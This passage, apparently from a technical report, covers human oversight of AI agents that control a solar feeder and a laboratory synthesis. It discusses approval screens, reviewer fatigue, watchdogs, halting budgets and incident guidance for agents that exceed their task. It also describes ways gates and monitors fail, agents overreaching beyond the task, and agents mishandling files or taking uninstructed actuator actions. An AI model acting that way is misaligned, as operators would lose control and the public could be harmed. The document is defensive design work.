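Giving the reviewer more evidence is more promising. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could detect methodological faults in AI-generated research, such as reporting only the best of many results. The model performed close to chance when it had only the paper, but significantly better on all four types of fault when it also had the logs and code. A reviewer of the overnight synthesis should likewise get the instrument's original data along with the agent's statement that the product is pure. If the instrument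 can't distinguish the product from an impurity, the laboratory needs another measurement, no matter which model reviews the data.

### What independent evidence costs

On the feeder, each request for smart-meter readings takes minutes, and the partial release needs time as well. More readings also cause more refusals, because each meter's error is another chance to exceed the limit. When Xia varied the number of meters under false data, the gate performed as follows:

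| Meters read | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 11% |
| 4 | 3% | 22% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 37% |

With four meters and no partial release, cutting each meter's constant error from 0.5% to 0.1% lowered refusals of safe requests from 36% to 9% and approvals of unsafe ones from 4.0% to 1.4%. An operator can weigh the price of more accurate meters against the solar power and staff time lost to refusals.

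Xia suggests using the extra check only when the predicted voltage is close to the limit. This saves time, but the prediction depends on the estimate, which may be false. An attacker who lowers the estimate far enough could avoid the check, unless the tests for bad data detect the larger change. The size of the requested release would be a safer trigger because the gate can read it from the command.

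A laboratory can run a blank and a calibration standard in every batch because they add little work, but a second instrument may be too slow for every sample. Suppose a robot screens 100 compounds and reports ten as promising. Measuring those ten again on another instrument can expose false successes, but it can't find good compounds that the first instrument missed. Also remeasuring five of the rejected compounds, chosen at random by software the agent doesn't control, brings the total to 15 extra measurements and gives the laboratory some chance of noticing that the first instrument reads too low.

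## Human approval and its limits

On the feeder, requests that the runtime gate rejects go to an operator. In the repaired synthesis workflow, the on-call technician approves each use of the toxic reagent. Both steps are human gates, which a run can't pass without a person's approval. A static check can confirm that every path includes the gate, but the gate prevents harm only if the person can recognise a bad request and stop it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a person in the loop may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it.

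### What the approver has to see

Suppose the agent asks to raise the cap of plant 3 by 3 MW. A prompt that reads "Approve new cap for plant 3?" gives the operator nothing to check. A useful request contains the following:

| What the operator needs | On the feeder |
|---|---|
| The exact action | Raise the cap of plant 3 by 3 MW until 12:30 |
| The evidence and its source | The digital twin estimates 1.030 pu, and a customer's meter read 1.038 pu at 11:58 |
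| The predicted effect | A rise of 0.015 pu, to 1.045 pu by the twin's estimate or 1.053 pu by the meter |
| The alternatives | Release only 2 MW, which gives at most 1.048 pu, or release nothing |
| The time left | The proposal expires at 12:10 |
| Authority to refuse | A refusal takes effect at once, keeps the old cap and needs nobody else's consent |

With this, the operator can see that the two sources disagree and that 2 MW would be within the limit according to both.

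The last step of a workflow can look harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the individual rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing looks wrong with the request. A technician who sees only "heat vessel 4 to 80 °C" would likewise see nothing wrong, even if the robot had put a substitute reagent in vessel 4 an hour earlier.

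The researchers gave 80 unpaid volunteers one of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
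| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, and they did equally badly (7 of 30 approved) when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. The statement of the combined effect also has to come from software that tracks each file's origin. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no warning of the rest.

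### Before, during or after the action

Approval before an action suits steps that nobody can undo, such as adding the toxic reagent. The price is that the work waits.

Under supervision, the agent acts while a person watches and can interrupt. This works if the action is slow enough to stop partway. If an agent raises several caps in steps over an hour, an operator who sees the voltage rising faster than predicted can stop the agent before the next step. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, combines approval with supervision. It asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

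Review afterwards suits small, reversible actions. An engineer might examine a sample of yesterday's minor cap changes and tighten the limits if some brought the voltage too close to 1.05 pu.

Some actions, such as a relay disconnecting a short circuit, finish before anyone can react. For these, people have to approve the limits in advance, leave enforcement to automatic equipment, and examine the records later.

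### How many reviews one person can handle

Suppose agents make 2,000 proposals a day across a utility's feeders and the gates refer 5% of them to a person. That gives

$$2{,}000 \times 0.05 = 100 \text{ reviews a day}, \qquad \frac{1{,}440 \text{ minutes}}{100} = 14.4 \text{ minutes between reviews}.$$

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) defines the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes. At ten minutes per review, 100 reviews a day take 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours.

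Control rooms already have guidance on a similar problem, the rate of alarms. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) draws on the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 and the industry guide EEMUA 191. Its target is about one alarm every ten minutes per operator console, because an operator needs roughly ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the process respond. It rates about two alarms in ten minutes as sub-optimal and more than two as poor. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the long-term maximum in these publications is 12 alarms an hour.

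A hundred reviews spread evenly over 24 hours come to about 0.7 every ten minutes, which is within the target. But if the operator's console already produces one alarm every ten minutes, the total is 1.7. Requests to export solar power come in daylight, and if all 100 arrive within eight hours, there is one every 4.8 minutes, which counts as poor even without any alarms. The comparison is rough, since the guidance is for large process plants and a review may take more or less work than an alarm.

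Even an acceptable average can hide long waits. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, treats referred requests as a queue. If requests arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$ and a single operator completes reviews at an average rate $\mu$, with review times that also vary at random, the average wait before a review starts is

$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu - \lambda)}.$$

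With 100 requests over 24 hours and ten minutes per review, $\lambda$ is 0.069 and $\mu$ is 0.1 per minute, so the average wait is about 23 minutes. Many proposals that expire after ten minutes would lapse before the operator opened them. A second operator would cut the average wait to about 1.4 minutes. With one operator, better screens that halved the review time would cut the average wait to 2.7 minutes.

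At the same rate, a technician on call for the laboratory would get 33 requests in an eight-hour night. That target is meant for people sitting at a console and is too high for someone who is asleep. The chemist therefore has to plan the run so that it normally needs no approval overnight, for example by having the robot add the toxic reagent while staff are still in the building. Night calls are then rare enough for the technician to take each one seriously.

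### How well people review what a machine proposes

People who work with automation sometimes accept its output despite evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. Its measured size varies widely. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

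Another experiment found a much smaller effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) looked at cases where AI advice contradicted a person's first answer in an identification task. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of these cases and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. The experiment didn't cover problems that people miss because the AI fails to flag them.

Some of the variation may come from differences among participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, though the radiologists show that expertise isn't enough to prevent it. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), less experienced physicians in a 2005 study were more likely to change their first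 diagnosis when decision-support software disagreed, and the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work.

In a simulated control room, the more visible problem was that people ignored the AI. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) had 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, handle three equipment failures in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI system that suggested what to do. Many in this group used the ordinary on-screen procedures instead, and some turned to the AI only when time was short. When the AI and the procedures seemed to conflict, people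 got confused and stopped using the AI. Others followed the AI but skipped crucial steps. The paper doesn't report how often these behaviours occurred, and experienced operators might behave differently.

The screen layout also caused errors. One participant triggered an emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because the buttons for both actions were blue. "Approve" and "refuse" buttons should therefore look different and be far apart.

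Long sessions make reviewers less attentive. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, with 1,053 paid testers. In each tester's session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

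These results warrant caution because Anthropic used them to justify replacing most approval prompts with its own product, and because the testers weren't protecting their own work. But real users also approve 97% of permission prompts, and some stop using them entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do.

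### Losing the skill to take over

An operator who rarely sets export caps by hand may do it badly when the agent fails. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. Drawing on aviation studies, she argued that automation increases the need for skilled judgement while weakening operators' skills through disuse and leaving them to monitor passively, which people do poorly. Because the agent handles the ordinary requests, the operator has less recent practice when dealing with the difficult ones.

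Skill loss is a plausible risk for people who oversee agents in control rooms and laboratories, but its rate among them has not been measured. CISA and its partners warn of it without giving figures. They recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses, and they list practice for emergencies as one benefit of human oversight. A utility could measure skill loss by having operators set the caps manually for one shift a month and comparing their speed and errors over the year.

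### Why keep people in the decision?

One reason to require human approval is accountability. A utility has to be able to name someone who accepted the risk of a release, and an agent can't take on that responsibility. But accountability justifies requiring approval only if the approver had the information and time to refuse, because otherwise the signature only identifies someone to blame.

People may also have information that the model lacks. An operator may have just heard by phone that a crew is working near plant 3, before anyone has updated the records, and no check on the digital twin would reveal this. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, by Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, reports that grid companies already combine the two kinds of information by using AI tools for decision support in control rooms, including GridOptions at the grid operator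 TenneT.

The experiments are evidence against relying on a person to catch every dangerous request in a long series of routine ones, but they don't show that human judgement is useless. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Reviewers seem to think more when they are asked fewer, larger questions, although some of the rejected plans may have been poor. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

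### Asking less often and checking the reviewers

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much harm they could do. Software blocks forbidden actions, approves low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person. Of the 2,000 daily proposals, it might block 40, approve 1,860 and refer 100.

Referring every action to a human reviewer could be less safe than referring only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each further one. Out of 125 difficult actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer was sent 64% of the actions, and 57% got through when the reviewer was sent all of them. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, which Turan didn't measure in real people, so the best share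 to refer in a control room could be quite different.

The low-risk group needs a precise boundary. An engineer can approve a range of actions in advance, such as releases of up to 1 MW that keep every predicted voltage below 1.04 pu, with a limit on the total per hour. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends letting routine work proceed within such limits, because too many approval requests can lower the quality of review.

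People can write the envelope badly. Among the first 94 participants analysed in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), those who wrote policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the task called for) than those who reviewed actions one by one. Even the second group approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions it saw in prompts. An engineer should therefore test an envelope on past requests before it takes effect.

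For the few actions that could injure someone, a laboratory can require two approvals. If each reviewer misses 20% of unsafe requests and their misses are independent, only $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of unsafe requests get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of the requests that the first misses, 10% get past both. Anthropic's test suggests that such overlap can be large, at least between a person and software. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check had missed, or 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. The second reviewer should therefore answer without seeing the first answer and, if possible, use different evidence. For the overnight synthesis, one person could check the procedure and the other the airflow reading.

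An organisation can test its reviewers by planting requests they should refuse. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes deliberate AI mistakes that operators could discover by comparing the output with other data. On the feeder, a planted request might contain a meter reading that puts the voltage over the limit. The gate must discard the planted request even if the operator approves it.

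A few planted requests can't establish that a reviewer is reliable. A reviewer who misses 26% of them still has a 5% chance of catching ten in a row ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). A run of 30 is stronger evidence, because even a reviewer who misses only 10% would be about as unlikely to achieve it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking the share of planted requests caught, along with the length of the queue, the time spent on each request and the share refused. If the load exceeds what the reviewers can handle, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or get more reviewers. If a reviewer catches planted requests in the morning but misses them after the sixtieth review of the day, that reviewer's limit should be about sixty reviews a day.

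## Halting conditions and safe states

A workflow needs a rule for what happens when the technician on call for an overnight synthesis doesn't answer, or when an operator has more requests waiting than one person can review. A halting condition is a stated condition under which a workflow must finish, pause or abort. Software can stop within milliseconds, but a hot reactor can't, so each halting condition must also lead to a safe state, in which the physical system can be left without causing harm.

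### Finishing, pausing, aborting and handing over

| How the run stops | What happens | Example | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | The run has reached its stated goal | The compound is ready, the heater is off and the robot has sealed the reagent | A measurement that confirms the goal without relying on the agent's report |
| Pause | The run takes no new actions but may resume | The robot waits for the technician before it adds the reagent | A state in which the equipment can wait for the whole pause |
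| Abort | The run gives up its goal and shuts down | The hood fails while the mixture is hot | A shutdown sequence for the stage the run has reached |
| Hand over | A person or another controller continues the work | An operator takes over the export caps | A receiver who has confirmed taking control |

Information goes out of date during a pause. If a run pauses at 1 a.m. and resumes at 4 a.m., the airflow reading and the technician's approval are three hours old, so the gate has to check both again. A handover to an operator can also leave a gap in control. If the agent stops at 12:00 and the operator notices at 12:03, nobody adjusts the caps for three minutes. Conventional control therefore has to keep working until the operator confirms the handover.

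### Why a run may never end by itself

Alan Turing's work of 1936 shows that no test can correctly determine, for every agent, whether the agent will stop based on its code. If such a test existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the test to its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "never stops". The test would be wrong about this program either way. Many particular programs can still be proved to stop, so engineers can restrict agents to designs that have such a proof.

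Passing the reachability checks doesn't prove that a run will halt, because it can stay in a loop. Suppose one agent drafts a procedure and another either accepts it, which ends the run, or sends it back. If each draft had an independent 80% chance of rejection, about 11% of runs would still be going after ten rounds ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$), and that share would keep shrinking with more rounds. But if the procedure needs a reagent that the laboratory doesn't have, the reviewer may raise the same objection every time.

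A budget guarantees that the run ends. Let $B_t$ be a whole number that can't go below zero, and let every step reduce it by at least one:

$$B_{t+1} \le B_t - 1, \qquad B_t \ge 0.$$

A run that starts with a budget of $B_0$ can take at most $B_0$ steps, whatever the language model writes. Computer scientists call a quantity like the remaining budget a ranking function.

The guarantee holds only if software outside the agent keeps the count and no step can add to the budget. Any agent that receives part of the work has to draw on the same budget. Each step also needs its own time limit, because a single call that never returns would use only one unit. A budget in money needs a minimum charge per step. Otherwise the steps could cost \$5, \$2.50, \$1.25 and so on, and a budget of \$10 would never run out.

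Retries make runs longer than people expect. Suppose a workflow has four stages and the orchestrator may retry each stage three times. Each stage can then run four times, which gives at most

$$4 \times (1 + 3) = 16 \text{ stage runs}.$$

Sixteen stage runs at 20 minutes each take 5 hours 20 minutes. If the orchestrator may also restart the whole workflow twice, the three attempts could total 48 stage runs and take 16 hours. A workflow that starts at 6 p.m. could then run until 10 a.m. the next day.

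Retries at different levels multiply. If a stage can be retried three times, and the software that calls the instruments also retries each call three times, a stage with one instrument call can make 16 calls instead of four. A dispenser might then add a reagent again after the first addition had already worked. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose attaching a timeout, a retry rule, a completion condition and a key that identifies repeated requests to each instrument call. If the dispenser adds the reagent but its reply gets lost, the software can use the key to recognise the second request as a copy.

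A budget alone doesn't ensure that an agent stops in a safe state, because the agent could use its last step to open a reagent bottle. Engineers can reserve enough of the budget to seal the bottle and cool the reactor, or have separate software do the shutdown without using the agent's budget. Separate software is safer because it still works if the agent crashes.

### How often agents stop at the wrong time

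The analysis of seven multi-agent frameworks mentioned near the beginning came from researchers at UC Berkeley, who published it in 2025 with a classification of failures called MAST. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives these shares for the three kinds of failure that concern stopping:

| Failure | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|
| An agent repeats steps it has already done | 15.7% |
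| An agent doesn't recognise that it should stop | 12.4% |
| The run stops before the task is complete | 6.2% |

Together they make up about a third of the recorded failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* presents the figures as rates in its own runs, but they are identical to the Berkeley team's, so they aren't a second measurement. *Maat* notes that the percentages changed between revisions of the Berkeley study, so they are less settled than their decimal places suggest.

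In the newer paper, agents using the language model Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. A rule that stopped every run at its first repetition would therefore have ended most of the successful runs. Some repetition is also necessary, because an agent that monitors a reactor has to read the same thermometer repeatedly. Lack of progress is a better sign of trouble. For example, the orchestrator could count the requirements that a draft procedure still fails, and pause the run if the count hasn't fallen after five drafts.

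*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined problems that developers reported in open-source projects. About 22% concerned orchestration and execution, which includes faulty handovers as well as both kinds of stopping error. This figure can't confirm the Berkeley percentages because it covers a broader group of problems and is based on reports instead of runs. In one example, from AutoGen, ending the agent that received a message didn't end the program. In another, from Flowise, a chain stopped after its first agent and never ran the others, which in the synthesis could include the agent that seals the reagent.

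The orchestrator therefore shouldn't accept an agent's message as proof that the work is done. For the synthesis, it can require that the heater draws no current, the mixture is below 30 °C, a switch shows that the bottle is closed, and the sample is in its rack.

### Stopping an experiment on statistical grounds

An experiment can stop at the wrong time even if all the equipment is safe. Suppose an agent uses a robot to compare two catalysts whose true yields are equal. The agent tests the difference at the 5% level after each batch and stops as soon as the result is significant. Each test is another chance for random variation to produce a false positive.

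The table assumes batches of equal size, normally distributed measurements and a two-sided test. The last two columns give the p-value required at every look to keep the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%.

| Number of looks | False-positive rate if every look uses 5% | Threshold with Pocock's correction | Threshold with Bonferroni's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
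| 5 | 14.2% | 0.0158 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 19.3% | 0.0106 | 0.005 |

If the tests were independent, the rates would be about 23% for five looks and 40% for ten. They are lower here because each look includes the data from earlier ones. An agent with no limit on the number of looks would eventually find a significant difference between any two identical catalysts.

Bonferroni's correction divides 5% by the number of looks. It is simple but stricter than necessary, because it ignores the overlap in the data between looks. Pocock's correction accounts for this overlap. The O'Brien–Fleming correction makes early stopping very hard and leaves the threshold for the last look almost unchanged. For five looks, its thresholds are roughly 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.008, 0.023 and 0.041. O'Brien–Fleming suits an experiment that should normally run to the end and stop early only for a very large difference.

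These versions require a plan for the number of looks, whereas an agent may check the results whenever it likes. A running score can deal with that. Suppose the robot tests the catalysts in pairs, and each has an even chance of winning if they are equally good. The score starts at 1. The software multiplies it by 1.5 when catalyst B wins and by 0.5 when catalyst A wins. If the catalysts are equal, the average multiplier is

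$$0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1,$$

so the score has no tendency to grow. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in 20, however often the agent looks. Eight wins in a row are enough to stop, because $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. Seven wins and one loss give only about 8.5. A conventional one-sided test planned for exactly eight pairs would have accepted that result, so the freedom to look at any time costs extra experiments.

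The experiment also needs a maximum size and the option to end as "inconclusive". Without that option, an agent that reaches the maximum has to claim either that there is a difference or that there is none. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such option and defended negative claims after weak tests.

Early stopping tends to exaggerate the difference too, since the agent is more likely to stop when random variation favours the better-looking catalyst. Repeating the comparison with a fixed number of runs gives a fairer estimate. If the hood fails after 12 pairs, the laboratory has to stop at once, but this safety stop doesn't bias the comparison as long as the failure had nothing to do with the yields.

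### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Cutting all power to a reactor turns off the heater, but it also turns off the stirrer and any cooling. Suppose the laboratory fits the reactor for the overnight synthesis with a cooling jacket. The temperature changes at the rate

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{P_{\text{reaction}} - P_{\text{removed}}}{mc},$$

where the numerator is the heat the reaction produces minus the heat that leaves the vessel, and $mc$ is the heat needed to warm the mixture by 1 °C. Take 1,000 joules per degree for $mc$ and 100 watts from the reaction. With the heater off and the jacket on, 120 watts leave the vessel and the mixture cools by 1.2 °C a minute. If the jacket stops as well, only 20 watts leave through the walls. The mixture then warms by 4.8 °C a minute and passes its 85 °C limit about a minute after leaving 80 °C. Many reactions speed up as they get hotter, so the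 real rise could be faster.

Doing nothing can be just as harmful on a grid. In the earlier example with three parallel lines, losing one overloaded the other two, and their protection then cut off 240 MW of supply. Disconnecting 40 MW of demand in time would have reduced the flow on each remaining line to its 100 MW limit and kept the other 200 MW supplied.

The safe state therefore depends on what the equipment is doing when the halt begins. For the synthesis, it might look like this:

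| Stage | Safe state | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot adds the reagent | Heater off, bottle sealed | Almost nothing, so it can last until morning |
| During the addition | No more reagent, heater off, stirrer and cooling on | Power and cooling until the added reagent has reacted |
| During the hold at 80 °C | Heater off, stirrer and cooling on | Power and cooling until the mixture is below 30 °C |
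| After a hood failure | Heater off, bottle sealed, room empty | An alarm that keeps people out, and cooling if the mixture is hot |

Cooling from 80 °C to 30 °C at 1.2 °C a minute takes about 42 minutes, so a backup battery for the stirrer and jacket should last at least an hour. The chemist has to approve each safe state because it depends on the reaction. Cooling can leave unreacted reagent in the vessel, so nobody should simply switch the heater back on the next morning.

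### A stop sequence for the overnight synthesis

The sequence should start if the temperature nears the limit, the airflow is below 0.4 metres per second, a thermometer reading is more than ten seconds old, a stage passes its deadline, or a person presses the stop button. The times below are illustrative.

| Time after the trigger | Action | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The gate blocks new commands from the agent | The robot's controller receives nothing further from the agent |
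| 5 seconds | The heater goes off, and the stirrer and cooling stay on | A meter shows no current to the heater |
| 30 seconds | The robot finishes sealing the bottle and stops moving | A switch on the bottle holder |
| 2 minutes | The temperature falls | The separate thermometer of the safety cutout |
| 2 minutes, if the temperature isn't falling | An alarm clears the room, and the reactor gets the emergency treatment the chemist chose in advance, such as cold solvent | The same thermometer |
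| 10 minutes without an answer from the technician | The system calls a second person, then the building's emergency service | The call record |

The agent may have crashed, so something outside it has to start the sequence. This can be a watchdog, a timer that triggers a stop unless it regularly receives a signal. The orchestrator could send a signal every ten seconds, and the watchdog could act after 30 seconds without one. If the heater takes another five seconds to switch off and the mixture is warming by 1 °C a minute, the temperature rises by about 0.6 °C over those 35 seconds, so the limits need a margin for this.

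An orchestrator stuck in a loop can keep sending the watchdog its signal, so for each stage the watchdog also needs a deadline that the orchestrator can't extend. The watchdog should run on a small separate controller with its own power supply and a direct connection to the heater's switch. The temperature cutout stays in place in case the watchdog fails too.

Zhang and colleagues propose similar protection during long waits, when an agent has nothing to do but the reaction continues. Their gate keeps monitoring and is meant to start a predefined shutdown after a timeout, a drop in measurement quality, or a loss of safety margin. If readings are out of date or the model's confidence is low, the system may only read instruments, ask a person, or reduce its activity. The team has a first version of the control software but hasn't finished testing the design on real equipment.

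An unanswered request for approval must never count as approval. The technician approves the toxic reagent before the robot opens the bottle or heats the mixture, so the run can pause safely at that point. The system could call the technician again after 10 minutes, call a second person after 20, and abort the run after 30. If the approval step came halfway through the addition instead, it might not be safe to leave the mixture for that long. Designers should therefore choose where to put a human gate based partly on where a delay does no harm.

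### A stop sequence for the feeder

The easiest way to stop a release on the feeder is to let it expire. Each command contains an expiry time, and the plant's own controller then lowers the cap to its previous level, even if the connection is broken. If an old controller can't run a timer, the operator can install a separate one or exclude that plant from temporary releases.

| Condition | Response | Illustrative time limit |
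|---|---|---|
| The agent is silent | The gate stops accepting its proposals and conventional control continues | 60 seconds |
| A meter reads more than 1.05 pu | The gate restores the old caps at the plants that affect this point | 30 seconds |
| A release expires | The plant's controller restores the old cap by its own clock | At the expiry time |
| The operator doesn't answer a request | The old cap stays, and the agent may submit one new request with fresh measurements | 10 minutes |

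Without the limit of one new request, an agent could fill the operator's queue with the same proposal every ten minutes.

Returning to the old caps can overload the substation transformer. Suppose the agent has released 4 MW of solar power and demand has since risen, so the transformer now supplies 17 MW of its 20 MW capacity. If all the releases end, it has to supply 21 MW. Before approving a release, the gate should therefore also simulate the release ending, using the highest demand expected before the expiry time.

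When power lines are overloaded, a lack of response can't count as a refusal, because each minute of waiting makes a blackout more likely. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance how much demand automatic equipment should disconnect, and in what order.

### Running without the agent

A safe state that lasts an hour is enough for a reactor, but a utility has to supply power for as long as the agent is unavailable. Many operators couldn't do this by hand for long. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* cites the survey, as The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. Respondents were judging their own organisations, and some of the other 85% may be able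 to run part of their service by hand, or all of it for a shorter time.

Government plans assume much longer interruptions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to prepare to isolate vital OT from the internet and other networks for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild it quickly. In May 2026, CISA started a US programme with the same name, which recommends planning for safe operation in isolation for weeks to months (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*). In July, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with Australia and other partners on isolating these systems.

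CISA wants operators to plan on the assumption that the internet, telecommunications and suppliers may be unreliable and that attackers may already have some access to the OT network, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. Under those conditions, an agent whose language model runs on a supplier's servers would stop working, as would a gate that needs a cloud service or a digital twin whose software checks its licence online. Recovery procedures can have the same weakness, and Crowell's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* advises operators to look for any that depend on licensing servers or business networks.

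Manual work may not be able to replace the agents fully. If a person needs ten minutes to study one of the utility's 2,000 daily proposals, two operators working around the clock can handle

$$\frac{2 \times 1{,}440}{10} = 288$$

proposals a day, or about 14%. Filling those two positions takes at least nine people working 40 hours a week, before any holidays or illness. A realistic fallback is to return most plants to fixed caps, accept the loss of some solar power, and keep the operators for the cases that affect the supply.

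CISA also recommends practising the switch to manual operation, which Crowell takes to mean running drills and tabletop exercises as well as writing plans. During a drill, operators might find that the only list of the conventional caps is in a database they can't reach during isolation. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* advises water utilities to keep an offline paper copy of their isolation plans and to remove connections to office systems that would make the plan fail.

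Isolation has limits, though. Duncan Greatwood, the head of the security company Xage, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers often enter through trusted connections or stolen credentials well before a crisis, so cutting the connections later may not remove the attackers. The security specialist John Strand points out in The IT Nerd that some old systems can't be isolated without serious operational problems. Owners should find out whether this applies to their system before giving an agent access, because they might be unable to disconnect the agent without disconnecting something essential.

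### Guidance for agents that exceed their task

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents with advanced agents. "Super intelligence" in the title is the US administration's term for AI. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. Their examples include manipulating physical actuators without authorisation.

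The practices call for a policy that sets out how to respond to defined scenarios and for infrastructure that enforces that policy automatically. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the policy should cover monitor failures as well as agent misbehaviour. On the feeder, the gate should stop accepting proposals if it loses its meter readings, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

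During an incident, the agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents and revoking the credentials they used, as the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. Automatic action matters because agents can fail faster than people can respond, a concern participants raised at a NIST workshop described in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Automatic action is still uncommon in business. In a January Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 11% said they automatically block an agent that oversteps its job, 38% wait for a person's approval and 24% only log the event, according to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*.

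Pausing similar agents makes sense because they may share the same fault. But if every feeder uses the same model, one incident takes all the agents offline at once, and the fallback has to cover the whole utility. Japan AISI's *AI-IRS* warns that operators who can't see how far an incident extends may suspend an entire system unnecessarily. Saul (2026), who heads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends preparing a decision tree beforehand that covers what staff can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. For the feeder, the tree could begin with pausing one agent, then all agents using the same model, and finally stopping every automatic change to export caps.

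The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, so infrastructure owners have to adapt them. Stopping a test on an isolated computer usually wastes only computing time, whereas stopping a control action can change the voltage in people's homes. The definition is also narrow for this purpose because it excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions. An executive of the security company Mitiga criticises that exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. A cap that is too high does the same damage whatever caused it, so the feeder's stop sequence shouldn't wait for someone to investigate the cause.

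Someone also needs the authority to stop the agent. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the supplier or the customer should have that authority when the agent is part of purchased software. A supplier can turn off its model but may not know what the customer's equipment is doing. At a utility, any operator on duty should be able to stop the agent, but restarting it should require the responsible engineer's approval.

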